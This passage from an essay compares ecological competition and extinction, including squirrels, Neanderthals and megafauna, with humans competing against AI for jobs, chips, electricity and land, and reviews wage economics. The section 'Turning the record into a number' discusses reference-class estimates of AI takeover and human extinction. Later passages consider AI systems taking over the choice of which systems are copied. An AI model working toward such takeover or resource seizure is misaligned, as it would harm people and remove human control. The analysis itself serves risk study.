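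Competitors may cause extinctions only when other factors help them. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* models species that coexist because some compete well while others spread well to empty sites. In the model, an introduced species can upset this balance if it has left its natural enemies behind and people keep bringing in more of it. Similar native species may then die out locally, especially if the environment is also changing in other ways. The extinctions come after a long period in which the natives become rarer.

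The low figures for competition also depend on how ecologists classify causes. When a farmer clears a forest and its monkeys die out, ecologists record habitat loss. But the farmer has taken the light, soil and water on which the monkeys' food depended, which is resource competition. The figures show that an introduced squirrel or shrub rarely eliminates another species by eating or growing better, but not that a species able to remake whole landscapes is a mild competitor.

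### Red and grey squirrels

In Britain, competition from grey squirrels and disease together drove the decline of red squirrels. Reds were most widespread around 1900. By then people had begun releasing greys from North America, and from the 1920s the reds' range shrank steadily. According to *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus*, about 160,000 reds remained in the United Kingdom, three quarters of them in Scotland.

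Grey squirrels eat many of the same seeds and nuts as reds and digest acorns better. They also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes them ill but usually kills reds that fall ill with it. Ecologists call this effect apparent competition, because one species declines as the other increases, but the harm comes from a shared enemy. Models suggest that greys replace reds up to 25 times faster when they carry the virus. That figure may be too high, since *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* notes that such models have generally assumed that every exposed red dies, when some survive.

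Mainland Europe is a partial control because it has grey squirrels, in Italy, but no squirrelpox. Red squirrels decline there too, and *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* attributes this to competition for resources, made worse by a parasitic worm that greys pass on. Competition therefore seems able to displace red squirrels without the virus, though more slowly.

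Neither cause explains the whole history. Red squirrels almost died out in Scotland in the 18th century, before any grey squirrels arrived, and *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* reports that biologists blame felled woodland, a colder climate and possibly disease. Greys later spread through Britain and Ireland while the pine marten, which preys on both squirrels, was largely absent. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* treats the marten's return as a way to control greys. A predator that harms the stronger competitor more can save the weaker one, and a tax on AI that spared human labour might help people in a similar way. The red squirrel was never close to extinction as a species, because it lives across Europe and northern Asia.

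### Neanderthals

Of all known species, Neanderthals probably had the niche most like that of modern humans. They hunted large animals, used fire, made stone tools and lived in many of the same valleys. They occupied Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years before they disappeared.

The archaeologist Tom Higham and colleagues (2014) dated material from 40 sites between Spain and Russia. They concluded that Neanderthals were gone from Europe by about 41,000 to 39,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans there for 2,600 to 5,400 years, or roughly 100 to 220 generations of 25 years each. At least one earlier modern human settlement did not last. At the Mandrin cave in southern France, excavators found signs of a modern human group from about 54,000 years ago and, above them, the remains of Neanderthals who had moved back in.

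William Banks and colleagues (2008) tried to separate the effects of competition and climate on Neanderthals and modern humans. They combined the locations of archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate to estimate the conditions each population could live in during cold and mild periods. The two populations used similar niches. In the mild spell after a severe cold period, the model still showed plenty of habitat suitable for Neanderthals, but their sites had contracted towards southern Spain and Portugal while modern humans expanded. The researchers inferred that modern humans had excluded them through competition. This argument by elimination makes climate a less likely explanation, but it includes no direct observation of competition.

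William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki (2016) added a level of culture for each population to the competition equations. A larger population sustains more culture, and more culture lets the land support more people. In this model, a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population, even if the two were equally intelligent, if the modern humans started with a large enough cultural lead. Displacement was more likely when populations grew faster than cultures changed, because the Neanderthals then had no time to catch up. It was also more likely when a cultural lead directly increased the harm one population did to the other. These results suggest that a small group of newcomers can be dangerous if its advantage increases as it grows.

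The climate scientist Axel Timmermann (2020) simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across Eurasia through abrupt climate swings. Neither the swings nor interbreeding alone reproduced the Neanderthals' disappearance realistically. The simulation matched the record only when modern humans were markedly better at exploiting food. But Timmermann chose the size of that advantage to fit the outcome, so his result shows that competition could explain the extinction but doesn't establish how large the advantage was.

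Other researchers doubt that Neanderthals needed a superior rival to die out. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals with no modern humans present. Inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population and random swings in births and deaths together created a considerable risk of extinction within 10,000 years. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) assumed that the two populations were equally good at everything, but that modern humans kept migrating to Europe from a larger population in Africa. In their model, modern humans still eventually replaced Neanderthals, who had no outside population to make up for their losses.

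Genetic evidence supports the view that there were few Neanderthals. A 2024 analysis by Liming Li, Joshua Akey and colleagues lowered the estimate of their breeding population from about 3,400 to about 2,400. It also found that Neanderthals and modern humans had exchanged genes repeatedly over some 200,000 years. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa carry about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) traced most of it to interbreeding over about 7,000 years, beginning roughly 50,000 years ago. Modern humans therefore absorbed some Neanderthals as they replaced them, but interbreeding does not explain why Neanderthals did not absorb modern humans instead.

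These explanations are compatible. Competition for game would have shrunk populations that were already small, making them more likely to die out by chance. Competition probably contributed, but nobody can yet say how much. Archaeologists have found very little direct evidence of killing between the two species, although people 40,000 years ago could have fought often without leaving any.

### Large carnivores and other large animals

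Human ancestors may have begun displacing other species long before modern humans existed. Søren Faurby and colleagues (2020) examined fossils of East African carnivores from the past four million years, when the region lost most of its variety of sabre-toothed cats and other large meat-eaters. Large carnivores died out faster as hominins, the human branch of the ape family, evolved bigger brains. Extinctions also tracked changes in vegetation, but not in rainfall or temperature. Faurby's team then compared where carnivores live in Africa today and concluded that vegetation was not a plausible cause. They suggested that hominins drove predators from fresh kills and took the meat, causing the predators to starve.

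The argument relies on a correlation between trends, and other things were changing at the same time. Tyler Faith and colleagues (2018) found that Africa's largest plant-eaters began to decline about 4.6 million years ago, well before the earliest evidence of hominins butchering animals. They attributed the decline to the spread of grassland. Having fewer large plant-eaters would have left large carnivores with less food regardless of what hominins did.

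The later losses were greater. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, according to the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky (2008), half of all mammal species weighing more than 44 kilograms died out, as did two thirds of their genera (groups of closely related species). The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths and marsupials the size of a rhinoceros. In Australia and the Americas, many extinctions came within a few thousand years of people's arrival. The climate was also changing, especially at the end of the last ice age, and specialists disagree about how much people and climate each contributed. Woolly mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they had vanished from the mainland.

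Hunting did much of this damage directly, but other animals suffered because people ate their prey. Haast's eagle, the largest eagle known, lived in New Zealand and fed on moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms. Polynesian settlers hunted the moa to extinction within a century or two of arriving around 1300, and the eagle disappeared too. People could displace the eagles with little direct harm to them, because they were better at catching moa and had other things to eat once the moa were gone.

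Barnosky also estimated the combined weight of all large animals, including people. For tens of thousands of years, human weight grew about as fast as the weight of other large animals fell, as if people were taking over a fixed supply of food. About 12,000 years ago the total crashed. It returned to its old level only shortly before the Industrial Revolution. Energy from coal and oil then raised it far above that level, and almost all of the gain went to people and their livestock.

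### Species that gained and species that kept apart

Some animals have benefited from human expansion, at least in numbers. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) estimated that wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes. People weigh about 390 million tonnes and domesticated mammals about 630 million, most of it cattle. Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

Cattle and dogs became numerous because people wanted something from them. Their wild relatives, which offered people less, did badly. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, and there are now a few hundred thousand wolves and many hundreds of millions of dogs. Being numerous hasn't meant living well. A chicken bred for meat usually lives for about six weeks, and people decide when it eats, breeds and dies. Usefulness protects animals only while people need them, and working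 horses lost that protection when engines replaced them.

Rats have survived alongside people even though people never wanted them and have spent centuries trying to kill them. They live on spilled grain and household waste because guarding every scrap would be more expensive than the damage they do. People in an economy run by AI might similarly live on resources too scattered or too low in value to be worth defending. However, rats also breed faster than anyone can trap them, and humans reproduce too slowly to withstand similar efforts to kill them.

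Chimpanzees and humans come closest to coexistence through separate niches. Their ancestors split six or seven million years ago. Chimpanzees' ancestors went on living mainly on fruit in African forests, while hominins increasingly moved into open country and ate meat. The two lineages coexisted for almost all of that time, but coexistence began to fail once people had a use for the forest. Farming, logging, disease and hunting for meat have reduced chimpanzees to perhaps 170,000 to 300,000, and conservationists classify them as endangered. At about 40 kilograms each, 250,000 chimpanzees would weigh 10,000 tonnes, and humans together weigh roughly 39,000 times as much.

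The human niche widened until it included that of chimpanzees, because people acquired axes, crops, roads and eventually chainsaws. Low overlap protected chimpanzees while people couldn't use forests, but protected them much less once people could. This is a serious difficulty for the idea that people will be safe once AI has moved on to other resources.

### Turning the record into a number

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to the arrival of superhuman AI to give a starting estimate of its effects. One of them is the appearance of a species much more capable than those already there. Freitas-Groff uses the share of existing species that such a newcomer drives extinct as a first guess at the chance that AI would drive humans extinct.

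Over fifty years, the estimates range from 0 to 67 percent, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69 percent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524 percent. (A later passage in the same report gives these means as 8.24 and 0.907 percent.) The range is so wide mainly because some estimates count humans as the only highly intelligent newcomer, while others count them as one of several.

| Share of species or genera lost | Humans as the only case | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over all primates |
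|---|---|---|---|
| Large-mammal species lost after humans arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large-mammal genera lost after humans arrived | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species, projected losses within 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.035% |

The averages assume that no ape or primate other than humans has caused an extinction. Freitas-Groff therefore divides the extinction toll from humans by the number of species (8 for great apes, 450 for primates) or genera (4 and 72). Most of the remaining entries are lower. For example, each introduced mammalian predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced plant-eating mammals don't raise it.

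With equal weights, the three figures in the first row have an arithmetic mean of 18.8 percent, most of which comes from the first figure. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean multiplies the odds and takes the cube root, which gives the small third figure much more influence and yields about 4 percent. Neither is the correct average. The arithmetic mean suits someone who is unsure which case applies and wants to allow for the bad one, while the geometric mean treats the figures as several forecasters' estimates of one probability.

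Timing lowers the fifty-year figures further. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would change the world no faster than a new species does. Under that assumption, the cases based on humans give no extinctions in the first fifty years. The other half goes to the assumption that AI's speed depends on how much computing it does, so that fifty years would be long enough for all the extinctions to happen.

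Dividing by the number of apes or primates is hard to defend as a guide to advanced AI, because it treats orangutans, which never became vastly more capable than their neighbours, as equally good evidence of what a vastly more capable newcomer would do. Without that division, the estimates based on large mammals return to 50 percent and above. Those estimates are high partly because they count only species over 44 kilograms, which breed slowly and which people found worth hunting. The 15.9 percent estimate for all mammals is less selective, although it projects losses from the current status of threatened species. People are large and slow to breed, like the animals that fared worst, but they also number eight billion and live on every continent, like the animals that fared best.

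In a footnote, Freitas-Groff says that competitive exclusion seems to have little empirical support and that these figures count somewhat against it. That is fair if exclusion means that similar species can never live together, but the equations don't imply that. The report also finds more reason to expect AI to take resources than to kill everyone. Across all its reference classes, which include corporations, governments and past inventions, the average estimate is between about 0.03 and 4 percent for human extinction by 2070, and 16 to 26 percent for the share of present human resources that AI would come to control.

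### What carries over to AI

The main causes in the extinction record apply least directly to AI, because software does not eat people or carry their diseases. Freitas-Groff sets this difference aside because predation, disease and overhunting are all ways of using an ecosystem without regard for the neighbours. But introduced predators have eliminated far more vertebrates than introduced competitors have, which is a reason to take the difference more seriously. An AI that killed people deliberately, or helped someone else do so, would be more like a predator, but that would be direct conflict, and its likelihood depends more on the AI's goals and weapons than on niche overlap.

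Habitat loss applies much better to AI. Power plants, mines and data centres replace farmland and forest, as human buildings did. A newcomer that remakes the landscape for its own purposes can harm its neighbours without being hostile to them or particularly skilled at gathering the food they eat.

Weaker competitors have often survived in places where the stronger one did badly or had no reason to go, as mammoths did on Wrangel Island and chimpanzees did in the forest. People may find fewer such refuges, since machines can work in deserts, in the Arctic and in space. But people have the advantage of a large population. Neanderthals may have had only a few thousand breeding adults, and many of the extinct birds lived on one island. A run of bad luck that would wipe out a population that small would have little effect on eight billion people, so competition would have to be severe and prolonged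 before human extinction became likely.

The faster pace of AI makes the comparison less favourable to people. Neanderthals and modern humans shared Europe for thousands of years, long enough for a small disadvantage to decide the outcome. AI would need a larger advantage to have the same effect in a few decades, but it may well have one, and people would have only a generation or two to adapt. They might also misread the early signs. In the model where introduced competitors kept receiving reinforcements, natives became gradually rarer long before any disappeared.

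Reinforcement from outside is also the factor people can influence most. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, modern humans replaced Neanderthals without being superior, because more of them kept arriving from Africa. AI likewise spreads into an occupation or a district because investors keep paying for more of it, even where it does the work badly at first. Governments can still limit the construction of chip factories and data centres, whereas Neanderthals had no way to stop migration from Africa.

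People also shape AI in a way that no native species ever shaped its invader. Developers choose which systems to copy and which to discard, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs. This comparison holds only while people control which systems get copied. If AI systems took over that choice, people would be closer to the position of wolves, or at best dogs.

Altman's proposal to merge with AI has a loose precedent in the interbreeding between Neanderthals and the people who replaced them. Only about 2 percent of those people's DNA came from Neanderthals, and the Neanderthals' own way of life ended. A merger with AI would therefore protect people only if they kept a much larger part in the result.

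## Where do humans and AI compete today?

Competition from AI shows up within months in records of hiring, electricity use and chip prices, whereas archaeologists have to infer from a few dozen sites whether Neanderthals and modern humans competed. The economic records show changes more clearly than their causes, because the pandemic, interest rates and trade disputes have also affected these markets.

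### Jobs for young people

The clearest sign of overlap in work is a shortage of entry-level office jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records from ADP, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

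Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but didn't push out those already there at a higher rate than before. The losses were mostly in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly used it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced staff. In the competition equations, the overlap coefficient seems to be positive for a beginner and may be slightly negative for a colleague aged 50.

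Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points, which was barely distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or AI may mainly affect graduate jobs, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT.

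Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, argued that the pattern was most likely not an early effect of AI. The gap has since widened from 15 percent in the July 2025 data to 19 percent. A single shock, such as the 2022 rise in interest rates, does not easily explain a gap that is still growing four years later.

The Banque de France, the French central bank, published a similar study in October 2026 with a research laboratory at the business school HEC Paris. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The gap between the two groups of occupations was 20.8 percentage points for this age group and 3.8 points for people over 50. Permanent hires of young software developers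 and engineers fell by 42 percent. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the loss in the most exposed occupations at 75,000 permanent contracts over a year.

The French researchers also studied about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 used AI intensively in early 2026. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*, the trend in hiring of young people had been worse at those firms than at others since late 2022, but their total employment had not fallen significantly relative to other firms'. The researchers measured AI use only in 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they could not establish that AI caused it.

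In November 2026, Statistics Canada reported little evidence that AI was driving the decline in youth hiring, based on labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Youth hiring had fallen more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could replace people, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Most hiring and separation rates were within their historical ranges or continued older trends.

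| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records | Administrative records of hires and departures | Labour force surveys |
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Measure | Number employed | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 | Six months before November 2022, compared with six months before August 2026 |
| Exposed jobs | Down 11% | Down 28.3% | 3.2% to 3.0% |
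| Less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. If a firm with 100 employees usually replaces the ten who leave each year but decides to replace only seven, its hiring falls by 30 percent and its workforce by 3 percent. The French figure therefore looks more dramatic than the American one, but the effect may not be larger. A hiring rate divides new hires by the number employed, so it falls less than hiring itself when employment is also shrinking.

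The Canadian study also covers a wider age range, including teenagers who work in shops and restaurants, and surveys reach fewer people in each occupation than a payroll database does. The American gap is also smaller in surveys, so the type of data probably explains some of the difference between the two countries. Canada has also faced tariffs and abrupt changes in immigration. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the Canadian researchers, pointed out that hiring in coding jobs had roughly doubled around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have been correcting for overhiring.

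Even within Canada, the answer depends on the method. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to those with low exposure, while job losses and resignations have remained similar between the two groups. In Norway, 35 percent of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable. If AI use alone destroyed entry-level jobs, Norway should have been among the first places where the effect appeared.

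There is good evidence that openings for young people have become scarcer in occupations exposed to AI in the United States and France. The evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker, although the age pattern and the concentration in automated tasks both suggest that it is. Genre and Parpais report from a Banque de France survey that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, and that firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

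### Layoffs and construction jobs

Layoffs account for less of the overlap than jobs that employers never open, though they attract more attention. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The bank also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had risen 319,000 above its trend since 2022.

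IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* explains why subtracting one number from the other doesn't show whether AI has created jobs on balance. The layoffs are announcements, some of which may never have been carried out, and they leave out hiring freezes and posts that firms didn't refill. Companies also choose which cuts to blame on AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, swings too erratic to reflect changes in the technology. The construction figure is an estimate of employment above trend, not a count of people, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. Laid-off workers such as graphic designers also can't move straight into jobs such as wiring data centres.

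Goldman's model of the whole labour market gives a better idea of scale. Earlier in 2026, the bank estimated that AI reduced American payroll growth by about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaced workers and added about 9,000 where it assisted them, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*. The net loss of 16,000 jobs a month is about 0.01 percent of American employment. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* describes an OECD survey in which employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff. Growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so the survey does not show that AI led them to hire.

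A small average job loss can hide heavy losses in a few occupations. Call-centre employment is 39 percent below its historical trend in the United States, 33 percent below in Canada and 27 percent below in Germany, according to Goldman research reported in Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*. Companies have been moving call centres abroad and replacing them with websites for years, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. But humans and AI overlap almost completely in answering routine questions from a script, and theory predicts the largest losses in this kind of work.

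### How fast the overlap in tasks is growing

Employment figures describe work that firms have already reorganised, so to see how the overlap might develop, researchers measure which tasks AI can do. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

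METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

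Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of what managers, teachers and lawyers do is closer to these tasks than to debugging a program.

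Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own staff, coding agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March 2026. So their horizon on real work was a few hours at most, not 27 hours. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring a model's training to 25 percent for writing one kind of specialised code.

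Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates the horizon for 80 percent success at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with several hours on the benchmark trend. Some of the discrepancy arises because METR's human testers are skilled but new to the task, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Naam is probably right that the overlap between humans and AI in real work is smaller than benchmarks suggest, but it is growing quickly. On OpenAI's figures, the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October.

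OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and the company has kept hiring for safety research, but people and software already compete for the same budget on these teams.

### How a richer buyer raises prices

Competition for inputs works through prices. When a rich buyer wants more of something whose supply can't grow quickly, the price rises until others buy less. AI companies can afford to bid high. Goldman expects companies' AI-related capital spending to exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs*. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, about what a typical full-time American employee earns in two weeks.

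People and machines have bid for the same crops before. Laws passed in 2005 and 2007 require American fuel suppliers to blend in biofuel, most of it ethanol made from maize, and ethanol plants now take roughly 40 percent of the country's maize. The economists Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, calculated what this did to food prices. The mandate diverted about 5 percent of the world's calories from maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. How far prices have to rise to make up for that depends on how strongly farmers and eaters respond:

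price rise ≈ share diverted ÷ (supply response + demand response)

They estimate that when prices rise 1 percent, farmers produce roughly 0.1 percent more and consumers buy roughly 0.05 percent less. Diverting 5 percent therefore raises prices by about 5 ÷ 0.15, or a third. Their more exact figure was 30 percent, or 20 percent if a third of the calories return to the food supply as animal feed. A small diversion can have a large effect on prices because people cut back on almost everything else before they eat less.

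Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) that the policy raised maize prices by 30 percent and the prices of other crops by 20 percent. Farmers responded by planting maize on an extra 2.8 million hectares. Economists still disagree about the size of the effect, since droughts and expensive oil also contributed to the food-price spikes of those years.

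Biofuel harmed some people much more than others. A family that spends half its income on basic grain loses about a tenth of its purchasing power when grain prices rise 20 percent. An American household hardly notices, because grain makes up a small part of the price of a loaf, and a farmer with maize to sell becomes richer. The cars' owners, rather than the cars themselves, outbid other buyers for the grain, helped by a law that required fuel companies to buy ethanol whatever it cost.

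### Memory chips

The largest overlap in inputs today is in computer memory. AI processors need a lot of it, as do phones and laptops, and a new memory factory takes years to build. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and orders for AI now take about half of available capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026).

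Part of that rise comes from cheap models disappearing, which raises the average even if no individual phone becomes more expensive. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. For someone in Lagos or Dhaka whose only computer is a $120 phone, this is direct competition for resources. These forecasts come from one firm, but the underlying shortage is well documented. Higher prices will eventually pay for new factories.

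### Electricity

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, according to *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency. The report projects that they will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Much of the 2024 total went to video, email and business software rather than AI, but AI accounts for a large part of the expected growth.

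Data centres' share of electricity use varies widely by place. In the United States, they used 4.4 percent of electricity in 2023, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected that share to reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. In Ireland, they used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, more than all the country's urban homes.

Data centres' effect on household electricity bills depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. A grid has large fixed costs, and a new customer who helps pay for existing lines and power stations can reduce everyone else's share. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory found in 2025 that American states where demand had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller increases in electricity prices.

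Electricity prices can rise sharply when capacity runs short. PJM, which manages the grid for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available at times of peak demand. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost, nearly two thirds of the total, to data centres, including some announced but not yet built. That averages about $140 per resident for the year, although businesses pay part of it. So far, data centres have raised bills noticeably in some regions, but there is little sign that they have done so everywhere.

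### Water and land

Data centres use a tiny share of America's water, although public complaints about them often concern it. The Berkeley researchers estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023. American farmers draw some 450 billion litres for irrigation every day, so a year of cooling equals less than four hours of irrigation. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed about twelve times as much water as cooling them. A single site can still matter a great deal to its neighbours. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

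Bardi worried that solar panels would take land from crops. A hectare of solar farm produces very roughly a gigawatt-hour a year, so supplying every data centre in the world with solar power in 2024 would have taken about 415,000 hectares, or 0.03 percent of the world's cropland. Maize for American ethanol occupies about thirty times as much land. Data centres' electricity use would have to double almost twelve times before their panels covered an area equal to all cropland. That would take about sixty years at the growth rate the International Energy Agency projects, and under twenty-five years if electricity use doubled every two years.

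Housing and data centres already compete for particular plots of land. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, some housebuilders have sold sites intended for homes to data-centre companies. Builders can usually put the homes somewhere else, but residents then have a longer drive to work.

### Who is bidding

In all of these markets, people still run the companies that are bidding. Much of the demand comes from members of the public, who use chatbots and pay more for their phones as a result.

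AI systems have begun to make some choices themselves, for instance when they compare products or screen job applications. In *AI–AI Bias* (PNAS, 2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues tested whether this puts people at a disadvantage. They gave language models pairs of descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to choose. The models tended to choose the item with the AI-written description, and did so more often than human judges who saw the same pairs. If AI purchasing agents behave the same way, a craftsman who writes his own product descriptions could lose sales to a competitor who has a chatbot write them.

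The experiments used only 13 human judges, so their preferences are an uncertain guide to which text was better. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and some of them tended to favour whichever description came first. The models were reacting to a style of writing, and nothing in the results suggests loyalty to other AI systems. The craftsman could remove most of the disadvantage by using a chatbot himself, but he would then be paying an AI company to reach his own customers.

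At the end of 2026, people and AI overlap heavily in routine office tasks and in memory chips. Competition for electricity is serious on some grids and slight on most, and competition for water and land is almost entirely local. AI has therefore affected least the inputs that keep people alive, while the overlap is growing fastest in the work people do to pay for them.

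## Could people still earn a living if AI did most work more cheaply?

Most households buy their food, housing and energy with wages. If AI could do most work more cheaply, a household without other income would survive only if its members still earned more than a subsistence wage. Economists who expect wages to stay above that level rely mainly on comparative advantage, a principle from trade theory.

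### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI unit (a robot and the computers that run it) can write 100 reports or do 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or do one repair. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up five reports for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs.

At a price of three reports per repair, a person who spends an hour on a repair gets three reports instead of one, and the AI's owner gets a repair for three reports instead of five. Both gain at any price between one and five, so the person always has something worth selling. The economist David Ricardo made this argument in 1817, using an example in which Portugal needed less labour than England to make either cloth or wine, but both countries gained when each specialised.

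So the person can find work, but the wage can't exceed the value of five reports an hour. Whether that is enough to live on depends on the price of the land, energy and materials that sustain a person. Suppose those resources could run half an AI unit instead. It would do ten repairs or produce fifty reports an hour, while the person does one repair. An AI company could therefore bid up to the value of fifty reports an hour for the resources, and the person could bid at most five, so a landowner would earn more by renting a field to the company than to the farmer who feeds the person.

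Ricardo's theory assumes that both parties exist. Portugal could buy English cloth or go without it, but it could not replace the English with more Portuguese.

The outcome changes if the growth of AI is limited by something that people don't need. If chips are so scarce that companies can't build more AI units even with more land and power, nobody will bid fifty reports for the person's share of the farmland. Rents stay low, and the person may live comfortably on three reports an hour. Much of the disagreement about AI and wages is about which input will be scarcest.

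### Fixed land and falling wages

Matthew Barnett made the pessimistic case in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI. Barnett considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means technology that can replace workers in every task, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. He starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

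Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1 and measure how much each input matters. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which here is aY/L.

AGI adds to the labour supply, L. If it multiplies faster than factories and roads, each worker has less to work with and the wage falls. This shortage need not last, since investors can build more factories and AGI would help them do it. But they can't build more land, so if labour and capital both grow m-fold, the wage falls by a factor of mᶜ unless technology improves.

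If c = 0.1, landowners receive a tenth of all income. A thousandfold increase in labour and capital then halves the wage and raises rents about 500-fold, so the wage buys only a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling A restores the wage but not the amount of land it buys, because in the equation better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion.

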